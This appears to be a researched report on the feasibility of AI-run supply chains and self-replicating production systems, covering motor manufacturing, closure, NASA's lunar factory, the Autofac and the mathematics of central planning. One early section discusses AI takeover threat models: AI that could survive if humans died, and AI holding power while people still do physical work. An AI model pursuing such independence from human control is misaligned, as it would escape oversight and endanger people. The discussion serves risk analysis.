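# Feasibility of AI-coordinated autonomous supply chains and self-replicating production systems

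## What fully autonomous production means

Fully autonomous production would be manufacturing that runs without human work. Machines would mine and refine the ore, make and assemble the parts, move the goods and repair one another, and AI would make the decisions that managers, engineers and buyers make today. Nobody operates such a system, but some factories already run for long stretches with nobody on the floor, and AI models that can carry out long tasks on computers have made people ask how much of the rest could be automated. Machines that ran the whole chain could also make more of themselves, so industrial growth would no longer be limited by how quickly new workers can be raised and trained.

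A supply chain consists of the linked firms, machines and transport that turn raw materials into a finished product. The word "chain" is slightly misleading. IEEE's reference page *Supply chains* describes a network in which several suppliers feed one manufacturer and the same firm sits at different points in different chains. The complexity scientist Doyne Farmer, quoted in Econlib's *The supply web*, prefers to call production a tangled web.

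### One motor, from ore to delivery

An electric car's motor is a useful product to follow, because motors also drive robots, pumps, conveyor belts and machine tools, and any industry that built its own machines would need many of them. A common kind contains thin sheets of special steel, copper wire, and magnets made with rare earth metals such as neodymium.

At the mine, geologists decide where to drill, and engineers decide where to cut next and which rock is rich enough to process. Crews set explosives, drive or supervise the trucks, and replace the parts that rock wears out. For the magnet metals, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), plants then crush and mill the ore, concentrate the useful minerals, separate the mixture into the oxides of individual elements, and turn those oxides into metal and then into the alloy powder that magnet makers use. Chemists and operators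 sample the solutions, adjust the process when the ore changes, and clear blocked pipes.

Someone has to choose how much silicon to put in a motor's steel, because more silicon reduces the energy the steel wastes as heat but makes it harder to roll. *E-motor production technology* (Flaherty, 2026) gives 3.5% by weight as the usual limit. The mill rolls the strip in several passes, generally to 0.35 millimetres or less, and coats it with insulation, while crews change the rolls and inspect the surface.

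At the motor factory, presses stamp the strip into thin sheets and stack them to form the stator, the part that stands still. Other machines bend stiff copper wire into U-shaped "hairpins", push these into slots in the stator, twist the open ends into place and weld them with a laser. Resin fills the remaining gaps. The rotor, the part that turns, has its own stack of steel sheets and carries the magnets. The factory heats this stack and chills the shaft with liquid nitrogen, so that the stack slides on and then grips the shaft as their temperatures even out. A car motor may spin at up to 20,000 turns a minute, so a machine mills away slivers of metal until the rotor balances. A test bench then accelerates the finished motor for 30 seconds and compares its vibration and forces with those of a known good one.

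Machines do most of this work, and people do the rest. Each coil of copper wire is slightly different, so someone has to set up the straightening again for each one. Martin Bauer of Wafios, which makes bending machines, told Flaherty that this can take an experienced operator two hours, and that the company has AI tools to simplify it. O*NET OnLine's *Coil Winders, Tapers, and Finishers*, the US government's profile of the trade, lists many more tasks that people do. Winders read the work order, pick the materials, load the machine, stop it to remove finished parts, line slots with insulation, test the result, record the readings, and take machinery apart to repair it. The United States had 12,200 of these workers in 2024. In the survey behind the profile, 87% reported using their hands continually or almost continually, and 46% reported a lot of freedom to make decisions.

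Delivery requires another set of people. Planners decide how many motors to make and how much stock to hold. Buyers choose suppliers and chase late shipments, dispatchers pick routes, customs staff check paperwork, and drivers and dock workers move the crates.

Engineers automated single links of this chain long ago. *Innovative electric motor manufacturing machine exploits advanced PClbus motion control technology* (2003) describes a line that Alliance Winding built for the motor maker Baldor. The line automated nearly every step from winding the coils to testing and packing, and it produced a motor assembly every 20 seconds. It still depended on outside suppliers for steel, copper and its own spare parts.

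### Four states of automation

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal by using software tools or machines. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for groups of coordinated agents that divide up a large task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. A supply chain would probably need such a group, since the mine, the steel mill and the motor factory all require decisions at the same time.

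Full automation means that machines do every physical and mental task in production. A factory with no workers on the floor is not fully automated if people still plan its orders or repair the power line that supplies it. Several arrangements lie between today's practice and a system that needs no people, and they differ in whether people or machines make the decisions and do the physical work.

| State | Who decides | Who does the physical work | If every person vanished |
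|---|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | People, with forecasts and suggestions from AI | People and the machines they operate | Production soon stops |
| AI-directed human labour | AI | People, with machines | Production soon stops |
| Factories that run without people | AI, inside the factory | Machines inside the factory, people in much of the rest of the chain | The factory runs until it lacks a material, a spare part or power |
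| Self-sufficient AI | AI | Machines along the whole chain | Production continues and can grow |

An AI adviser might forecast next month's demand for motors and propose an order for copper, which a buyer then approves, changes or ignores. Under AI-directed human labour, the AI makes that decision instead. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which workers wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watches, advises each of them in real time, and adjusts the plan for the whole project. Such a system needs no new robots, so it could arrive early and let an AI control a good deal of physical production well before machines replace human workers.

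A factory that runs without people may still depend on hundreds of suppliers where people work. Self-sufficient AI would not have that dependence. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined it there in January 2026 as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and industry behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Meeting this definition depends on what has been built as well as what AI can do. For example, AI systems might be able to maintain a power grid by operating robots but still be unable to survive alone, because people had kept that job and nobody had built the robots. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do odd tasks and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

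This matters for catastrophic risk because an AI that relied on people for power, repairs and chips would destroy itself by killing them. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, lists the ability to keep operating without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Dependence on people offers less protection against a loss of control, because AI systems might hold power over the world while people still did key physical tasks for them, as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence.

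### How a network of factories could copy itself

A self-replicating production system is a set of machines that together can make another complete set, even if no single machine can copy itself. Forethought describes an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and considers it unlikely that individual robots will replicate.

A robot arm needs motors, and so does the machine that bends copper wire for motors, but neither can make the other alone. A group that also includes a press, a laser welder, a steel mill, a copper smelter, a magnet plant, the mines that supply them, and the trucks that run between them comes much closer to being able to produce a second group like itself. It still lacks computer chips, bearings, lubricants, and many other things. The world economy already makes all of its own machines, but with people working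 at nearly every point. The open question is whether machines could replace them.

Doubling time measures how fast such a system grows. It is the time a stock, such as robots or industrial output, takes to double. A stock that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power *t*/*T* in *t* years. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to Forethought. That is growth of about 12% a year. At that pace the stock would quadruple in 12 years, whereas with a doubling time of one year it would grow by a factor of 4,096.

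A short doubling time is evidence of self-replication only when the system itself produces the new machines. People and ordinary factories built today's robots, and a spending boom could double the number of robots quickly for a while with human workers on every production line.

### Four questions that people confuse

People often conflate four largely independent questions about autonomous production: whether it is physically possible, whether AI could do the planning, how long the build-up would take, and whether anyone would choose to build it.

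There is fairly good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that people have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. But remote control was worth its price only where a person could not be present, and these examples do not show whether machines could do every job in a steel mill cheaply and reliably.

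Planning can fail even where the machines are good enough. A robot may wind motors perfectly while the AI running the factory orders too little copper or misjudges which repairs can wait. An AI may also plan very well but depend on people to do all the physical work.

Time is another constraint, which good planning can reduce but not remove. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, assuming that AI can already do human work and that the economy puts its output into growth. The calculation does not estimate when this growth would begin.

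Whether anyone would build such a system depends on politics and incentives. A commenter on the forum page for Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, agreed that Binder's analyses show rapid industrial growth is possible but objected that they reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder does address likelihood, arguing that a state that banned the robots would lose the profits to its neighbours, and that a country that abstained would fall behind its rivals in industrial and military strength. This is a plausible account of the pressure on governments and firms, but it is a judgement about how they would behave, which production statistics cannot confirm.

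### What would have to hold

For the motor's whole supply chain to run and multiply without people, seven conditions would have to hold.

- The system needs a nearly complete set of production steps. Engineers call the share of its own needs that it can supply its closure. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a forum post of January 2026, proposes an automated core of mining and manufacturing that buys in only a few things, such as semiconductors. One reply objects that almost every industry lies within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so the core would have to match the economy of a large country. The post's author accepts that it would be very big, but expects it to be far smaller than today's economy, because so much of current manufacturing makes consumer goods.
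- Planning has to be sound over long periods. Somebody or something must order thousands of materials in the right amounts, and recover when a forecast proves wrong or a machine breaks.
- Goods have to move between sites without drivers, dock workers or warehouse staff. That includes loading and unloading, which are easy to forget beside the self-driving truck.
- Robots must manage the work that ordinary automation leaves over, such as repairs and the handling of soft or floppy parts. The author of *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* notes that wiring harnesses, the bundles of flexible cable in a vehicle, still require people, and suggests designing products without them.
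- Scarce inputs have to be available. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, by the IEA's figures, so a motor factory elsewhere could have perfect robots and no magnets.
- There has to be enough time. Construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a factory and getting output from it, limits how soon one generation of machines can help to build the next.
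- People have to permit it, or at least fail to prevent it, for as long as they control land, power, money and borders. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that when China introduced export controls on rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut production or suspend it for a time. Their factories still worked, and what they lacked was a supplier with permission to sell.

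## Machines that build copies of themselves

An industry that made all its own machines would have to produce something as complicated as itself, which many people have thought impossible. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a study in the summer of 1980, lists the usual objections. One is that no number of cars could build the assembly line that makes them, so perhaps machines can only make simpler machines. Another is that a machine that copied itself would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

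The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His answer concerns only logic and leaves open where a real machine would get its parts and power. Later designers have spent most of their effort on that problem.

### How von Neumann's machine copies itself

The lecture describes a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. The machine consists of three devices and a set of instructions.

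- The constructor, A, builds whatever its instructions describe, using parts from the reservoir.
- The copier, B, duplicates any instructions it receives, without acting on them.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order and releases the finished product.

Write D for the three devices together and I(D) for the instructions that describe how to build D. Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, puts the work of the constructor and the copier into formulas, in which X can be any product:

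A + I(X) → A + I(X) + X

B + I(X) → B + I(X) + I(X)

To copy the whole machine, the controller gives I(D) to the constructor, which collects parts and builds a second D with an empty instruction slot. The controller then gives the same I(D) to the copier, puts the duplicate into the slot, and separates the two machines, each of which now has its own instructions.

The machine avoids the endless series of descriptions by using its instructions twice, first carrying them out and then copying them. I(D) describes D but not itself, because the copier can duplicate the instructions without a description of them. The machine needs both the constructor and the copier. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that a constructor alone could build another constructor if given the right description, but the offspring would have no description of its own and could not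 reproduce.

Living cells divide the labour in a similar way. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) compares the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to an enzyme that copies the instructions without carrying them out.

Von Neumann saw some merit in the worry that machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, because a parent seems to need a full description of its offspring as well as the equipment to act on it. He replied that a product's complexity can come from the instructions, which may be much larger than the constructor. A fixed constructor can then build things bigger and more complicated than itself, much as one computer can run programs of any length. He thought that very simple machines can probably produce only simpler ones, but that machines above some minimum level of complexity don't have this limit. If the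 instructions also describe an extra product, the machine makes that product as well as its own copy, so a self-copying factory could also make something useful.

The argument requires that A can build D, which, as Sayama notes, is far from trivial. This condition matters a great deal for real factories. Von Neumann proved that such a machine exists in a cellular automaton, an imaginary grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. Each square had 29 possible states, and the machine and its instructions filled about 200,000 squares. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work, nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995, and the design made no provision for fuel or maintenance.

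A physical machine that copies itself from a reservoir of parts is less impressive than it sounds, because the parts are supplied already finished. NASA gives the extreme example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The result is a working copy, but nobody would learn much from it. Any claim about a self-copying machine therefore depends on which parts others have supplied.

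### Closure, and why the last few per cent are hard

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines that would copy themselves from raw materials instead of a stock of ready-made parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes his plan for "artificial living plants", machines on the seashore that would take minerals from air, water and sand, and energy from sunlight. If each machine made one copy a year, a single machine would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years.

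How near a system comes to Moore's plan is a matter of its closure. Freitas and Merkle distinguish several kinds:

- Matter closure means that the system can obtain and process every material it contains.
- Parts closure means that it can make and assemble every component.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right forms, for all this work.
- Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside help. A lunar factory that people steered from Earth would not have it, even if the factory made every one of its parts.

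A system with complete closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself. It must also make enough of each part on time. A factory that needs 80 bearings a month but can make only 50 will not copy itself on schedule.

A factory can have high closure for one product and still be unable to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle recount that Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal and rubber and turned out cars, making nearly all the parts on site. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to produce its own furnaces, presses and lathes.

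Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated attainable closure at 90–96% of weight, though for factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves. Suppose a self-copying factory weighs 100 tonnes and reaches 96%, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. After ten doublings, one factory has become 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones have needed 4,092 tonnes of imports. Shipping them complete would have taken 102,300 tonnes, so 96% closure cuts the freight by a factor of 25.

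But the required imports double along with the factories. The last doubling requires 2,048 tonnes, half of the total. If the supplier can deliver only 400 tonnes a year, the system can add no more than 100 factories a year however many it already has, and its growth becomes linear instead of exponential. Even if imports are a small share of each factory, the growth of the industry that supplies them limits the growth of the whole system.

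Weight also understates how hard it is to make the parts that must still be imported. These are usually computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but take elaborate equipment to make. The researcher George Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, observes that it takes many tons of machinery to produce a few ounces of microchips. A factory that added a chip plant to replace a few kilograms of imports might have to build another chip plant each time it copied itself.

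Each machine added to fill a gap has its own parts, some of which will be new to the system. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the list of parts is finite only if making each kind of part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind. The total is the sum of a geometric series, so a design that begins with 1,000 kinds of part and needs an average of 0.5 new kinds for each will end up with 1,000 / (1 − 0.5) = 2,000. At an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and at 0.99 it is 100,000. A modest change in the design could therefore determine whether closure is practical.

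Making the system larger eases part of this problem. A single chip plant can serve thousands of factories, so the tonnes of equipment needed to make chips matter less in a large network than in a compact machine. But a large network also requires building much more before the first complete copy exists. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and no experiment since has determined it.

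### The lunar factory of 1980

The 1980 study for NASA produced the best-known design for a complete self-copying factory. Freitas and Zachary describe a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the lunar soil into slabs for a floor. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the factory and bring the soil to a chemical plant, which separates it into useful elements. Casting machines and lasers turn these into parts, and other robots assemble the parts and make repairs. A roof of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts. Unpacking takes a year. The factory then makes 100 tonnes of its own kind of machinery annually.

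The study's two main figures, 100 tonnes and one year, were inputs. The team chose 100 tonnes because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much and earlier studies had used similar figures. It picked one year as a trial value for similar reasons. The team then checked whether plausible machines would fit these figures, and found that they did, but only loosely, with estimates of the power required ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

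The study aimed for more complete closure than its predecessors. According to Freitas and Merkle, its target was 100% for materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still supply some of the control. The seed even included a chip plant, with an estimated mass of 7 tonnes and a power demand of 20 kilowatts.

For materials, at least, Freitas and Zachary could test this aim with numbers. They calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of an element for one kilogram of new factory. This extraction ratio is

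*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the factory's weight, *I* is its share of the soil's weight, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover, which they took to be 0.93. An element that makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil has a ratio of 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.001), or about 11. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the scarcest one, relative to need, determines how much soil the factory must dig.

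| Composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry as a whole | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. A factory with the composition of US industry would therefore have to dig over 200 times more soil to obtain the last tenth of its materials. Freitas and Zachary concluded that importing 5–10% of the materials from Earth might be cheaper. If the aim was full independence, the designer should use only a few common elements.

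These figures cover only chemical elements. A system could have soil with enough iron and chromium for a ball bearing and still be unable to make one. The study's estimates for fabrication and assembly were much cruder.

Its growth forecasts also deserve caution. If each factory builds one copy a year after the first year of setting up, there are 512 factories after ten years. In the paper's faster case, all the factories work together on each new one, so the second takes half as long to build as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N* then reaches ten years when *N* is about 12,000, which corresponds to an output of more than a million tonnes a year. This requires thousands of factories to share the work of building a single copy without waiting for one another, and it allows for no construction lag.

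### Reaching closure in stages

Sending a complete replicator to the Moon is expensive, and leaving out the chips means shipping ever more of them later. To avoid both problems, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one.

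The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate by remote control. This equipment builds a cruder second generation, because the local alloys are poor. The model assumes these machines must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. Later generations add plastics, better metals and larger plants, and eventually lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon.

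Electronics are the last thing to be made entirely on the Moon. The second generation imports complete electronics boxes. The third builds circuit boards and simple components but imports the chips. The share of electronics made on the Moon then rises from 90% to 95%, 99% and 100% in the sixth generation. By then the system should also run with almost no human supervision.

In the model, the version with the fastest manufacturing needs 41 tonnes of landed equipment and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 robots. A slower version needs 12 tonnes from Earth and ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. When the team ran the model without local chip-making, the weight of imported chips grew exponentially, as in the calculation for the 96% factory.

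The plan is attractive because nobody has to design a complete replicator at the outset, and because one site can make chips for the others. But the percentages for electronics are targets that the team entered into a spreadsheet model, so the model cannot show that robots could meet them. The growth curves also assume that each printer produces 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial machines at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds a generation could take up to ten years instead of two, though Metzger and colleagues expected casting to make up much of the difference. They left out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the remote operators.

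### The Autofac, a machine shop in a shed

Other designers have planned for production on Earth and limited the task to metalworking. William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, visited a machinery company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that maintained its lathes and milling machines with its own toolmaking shop. He concluded in 1980 that a machine shop with skilled operators could copy itself if it could make every part of every machine in it. In his report, much of which Freitas and Merkle reprint, he suggests replacing the operators with mobile robots. The shop would also build the robots, except for their computer chips.

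Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, developed a smaller version of this idea in detail. His Autofac, named after a science fiction story, is a 50-kilogram metal shed about one metre on each side. Inside are a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a furnace, a sheet roller, a wire-drawing machine, and attachments for grinding ball bearings and winding motors. Someone puts in a 60-kilogram package of steel and other supplies. The machine builds a second shed against its own back door, fills it with tools, and signals after about a month that the copy is ready.

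AI in a remote data centre would do the machinist's thinking. Feynman assigns arithmetic to a calculator, long-term planning to ordinary project software, and tool movements to the programs that machine shops already use. The AI chooses the next task, clamps the parts, notices when something goes wrong, and asks a person for help if it gets stuck.

He estimates the copying time by starting with a human machinist, who would need about a year to build another full-size machine shop. Tools at one-fifth scale finish a part in one-fifth of the time if they move at the same speed. The robot works around the clock, which makes it four times faster, but it is clumsy, so he doubles the time. One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

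By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including the copper wire and all the electronics. Feynman derived these shares from the whole US economy rather than from a parts list. He proposes putting the machines on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build wind turbines and steel mills as their numbers grow. After three years there would be a billion machines. At 3 kilowatts each, they would draw 3 terawatts, not far below the world's current rate of electricity use. They would also need over a million tonnes of parts from outside, not counting lubricant.

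Readers raised many objections, and the discussion is at least as informative as the design:

- *The 2% contains most of the difficulty.* One reader argued that the value of the inputs, or the number of people needed to make them, is a better measure than weight. Feynman agreed that these parts are far more valuable per kilogram than steel.
- *Automated machining needs constant attention.* An engineer described a company that had tried for more than ten years to automate its production fully. Operators still replaced cutting edges once or twice a shift, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right afterwards, and sometimes cleared tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman replied that a robot with two arms could do all of this, and that each solution would pass to every Autofac. He admitted that the scheme fails unless new problems per machine decline faster than the number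 of machines grows, and called this "a hope and only a hope".
- *Errors could build up over the generations.* A drill bit made by a slightly worn machine might be slightly worse than the original. Feynman answered that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, by grinding surfaces against each other. In the course of this exchange he found that he had left abrasive powder off his list of inputs.
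- *Simple designs waste resources.* Manufacturers use carbide cutters and plastic housings because these are cheaper overall. Feynman accepts the loss for the sake of speed. By his figures, a year of copying would produce about 1,000 Autofacs or four full-size machine shops, and the Autofacs would weigh twice as much in total.
- *Metal parts are only the beginning.* The same engineer put the work of designing a system for nearly arbitrary metal parts at 100 to 1,000 years of top engineers' time. To go further, the system would need circuit boards, plastics, lubricants, furnace linings and more, and each of these brings in further processes.

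The replies about cutting tools and precision are fairly convincing, since machinists a century ago worked without carbide and plastics. The reply about unexpected problems is much weaker, as Feynman acknowledges, because it depends on how often new kinds of failure appear, and nobody has run such a machine to find out. He also says that the rival approach, putting humanoid robots into existing factories until the robots build themselves, might well be the one that succeeds.

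### What engineers have built

The first physical machines that copied themselves were toys. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made shaped blocks that hooked together into pairs when he shook them in a tray, but only if the tray already held one pair to serve as a pattern. Homer Jacobson did something similar with carriages on a model railway.

Later groups used robots. At Johns Hopkins University, Gregory Chirikjian and his students used Lego kits to build robots that could find a few large pieces and push them together into another robot. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a tower of four ten-centimetre cubes, each containing a motor, electromagnets and a small computer. The tower bent over, picked up fresh cubes from fixed places and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The new tower could then do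 the same, as long as people kept supplying cubes.

In 2025, Lipson's later group at Columbia University published related work on robots made of magnetic bars that lengthen and shorten. A robot can grow by attaching loose bars or taking them from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot moved downhill faster after adding a bar that it used like a walking stick. This is a step towards machines that repair and extend themselves with salvaged parts, but people still manufactured every bar, including its motors and battery.

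The RepRap project developed machines that make many of their own parts but leave the assembly to people. Adrian Bowyer started it at the University of Bath in 2005 to design a cheap 3D printer that could print as many of its own components as possible. In 2008 one of the machines printed a full set of plastic parts for another, which made up roughly half of its components, not counting nuts and bolts. Owners have to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods, heating elements and plastic, and assemble the printer by hand. RepRap printers still spread widely, which shows that partial closure can be useful when the imports are cheap and easy to order.

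No machine yet built comes close to turning raw materials into a copy of itself. Designs that start from raw materials exist only on paper.

| System | Status | What it receives | What it does itself | What is missing between raw materials and a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell cubes | Built | Finished cubes in fixed places, and power | Stacks four cubes | All mining, refining and manufacture |
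| RepRap | Built | Plastic, motors, electronics, metal parts | Prints about half its parts, not counting fasteners | Materials, most working parts, and assembly |
| Autofac | Design | Steel, lubricant, electronics, power, remote computing | Makes and assembles its metal parts | A working prototype, then steelmaking, power and chips |
| NASA's lunar factory | Design | Lunar soil and sunlight | Everything, though people might help to control it | A demonstration of the whole system |
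| Plan of Metzger and colleagues | Spreadsheet model | At first, machines and electronics from Earth | Everything, by the sixth generation | Autonomous robots and local chip-making, then a demonstration |

### Measuring how hard a copy is

The systems built so far are hard to compare by closure alone. The Cornell tower assembles 100% of itself. A RepRap printer makes about half of its parts and assembles none of them, but it does much more of the manufacturing than the tower does. Chirikjian has proposed two measures that capture these differences.

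His degree of self-replication compares the complexity of the whole robot with that of the parts it starts from. The score is high when a complex machine is built from many simple, similarly complex parts, and low when one or two parts already contain most of the machine's complexity. The Cornell tower scores low because a single cube is nearly as complex as the whole tower. The robot that inserts a fuse also scores low. An Autofac would score high on its steel frame and gears but low on its electronics, which arrive in a small package containing most of the complexity.

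The other measure is the entropy of the inputs, or how disordered the parts are when the robot finds them. If a part can be in any of *W* equally likely positions, its entropy is log₂ *W* bits. A part that always arrives in the same holder has an entropy of zero. One that could be in any of 1,000 places, facing any of eight directions, has an entropy of log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. The robot has to remove that uncertainty with its sensors and grippers before it can use the part. For 100 such parts, placed independently, the total is about 1,300 bits.

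Here too the demonstrations have been easy cases, because their builders put the modules in known places or marked the way to them. Working from von Neumann's reservoir of floating parts would be much harder. Working from a mine would be harder still, because the machine would first have to make the parts, from ore that varies from one load to the next.

Designers can lower the entropy by making parts symmetrical, as Chirikjian recommends, which leaves fewer wrong ways to fit them. A cube that works in all 24 of its orientations saves the robot log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, compared with a cube that fits in only one. Factories use trays, pallets and feeders for the same purpose, so that a robot rarely has to search for a part or turn it over. A self-copying factory could use them too, but it would also have to make them.

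## The problem of planning a whole supply chain

A network of factories that could make all its own parts would still need a plan for how many of each to make, where, and in what order. Making too few bearings would delay the motors that need them, while making too many would use up steel needed for other machines. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could make such decisions for a whole economy. They had governments in mind, but many of their arguments apply equally to an AI running a chain of mines and factories.

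### A plan for two factories

Planners often write the problem as a linear programme. They look for the quantities that minimise a total, such as cost, within a set of limits. The total and the limits are all weighted sums of those quantities. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, traces the method to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who devised it in 1939 after he was asked to plan plywood production.

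Suppose two factories can both make copper windings and assemble motors, and each motor uses one winding. Customers have ordered 40 motors and 40 spare windings. Moving windings between the factories costs nothing.

| | Factory 1 | Factory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Making one winding | $100, 1 hour | $120, 1 hour |
| Assembling one motor | $200, 2 hours | $300, 2 hours |
| Machine time available | 100 hours | 100 hours |

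Write *w* for windings and *m* for motors. The task is to minimise

100*w*₁ + 120*w*₂ + 200*m*₁ + 300*m*₂

subject to two material balances, which ensure that output covers every use of each good,

*m*₁ + *m*₂ = 40

*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 40 + *m*₁ + *m*₂

and two capacity limits,

*w*₁ + 2*m*₁ ≤ 100

*w*₂ + 2*m*₂ ≤ 100

where no quantity can be negative.

The balances fix the totals at 40 motors and 80 windings, so factory 2 must make whatever factory 1 does not. The total cost in dollars is then 21,600 − 20*w*₁ − 100*m*₁. Factory 1 is cheaper at both jobs, but it has only 100 hours and the whole order would take it 160. Each hour it spends on windings saves $20, while an hour on motors saves $50. It should therefore assemble all 40 motors, which takes 80 hours, and make 20 windings in the time left. Factory 2 makes the other 60 windings. This plan costs $17,200, compared with $19,000 if factory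 1 made all the windings first.

The solution also gives shadow prices, which show how much the total would change if one of the limits moved slightly. With one more hour, factory 1 could take over a winding from factory 2 and save $20, so its time has a shadow price of $20 an hour. Factory 2 has 40 hours to spare, so an extra hour there would save nothing. An order for one more motor would add $360 to the total. Making it entirely in factory 1 would cost $300 directly, and the three scarce hours it used would add another $60.

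### What gets harder with size

The Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, by the economist Alec Nove's count. Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay on the mathematics of planning, points out that a plan must also count the same product in different places separately, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. A plan covering a thousand places has 12 billion quantities to choose, and specifying dates multiplies that number again.

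Many decisions are also all-or-nothing. Suppose factory 1 must spend $500 to set up its winding line before it can make any windings. Making 20 windings there saves only $400, so the best plan is now to leave the line idle and have factory 2 make all 80. A planner could not discover this by small adjustments, because going from 20 windings to 19 saves none of the set-up cost. It has to compare the plans with and without the line. With 50 such choices, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion. Routes and schedules are difficult for the same reason, because a truck either visits a site or does not. Good software can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind.

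The optimal plan is also fragile. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) explains that the optimum of a linear programme lies at a corner of the set of possible plans, where several limits apply at once, so a small deviation in the wrong direction breaks one of them. The paper instead seeks plans that keep some distance from the limits. In the example, factory 1 has no spare time. If it loses ten hours to a breakdown, factory 2 can take over ten windings for an extra $200, but only if someone revises the plan in time, so a calculation that took a month would be useless.

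### Whether the arithmetic is feasible

Older estimates of the computing required were discouraging. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* repeats a Soviet economist's claim that the world's whole population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, showed that the computing time depends heavily on the method. They assumed 10 million products and a supercomputer of the mid-1980s. Solving all the balances exactly would take about *n*³ steps for *n* products, far too many for such a machine. But if each product has only about 100 direct inputs, the computer can ignore the other goods, and twenty rounds of approximation take 10 million × 100 × 20, or 20 billion, steps. This calculation finds output levels that balance when each product has a single recipe,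 but it does not choose the cheapest of several recipes.

Shalizi considered the harder problem of finding the best plan. With the standard methods of the time, the work grew roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of variables, so a problem 1,000 times larger took about 30 billion times as long. On the generous assumption that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, he calculated that 12 billion variables would take a thousand years. He estimated that hardware would have to improve steadily for half a century before it could solve the larger problem in one second.

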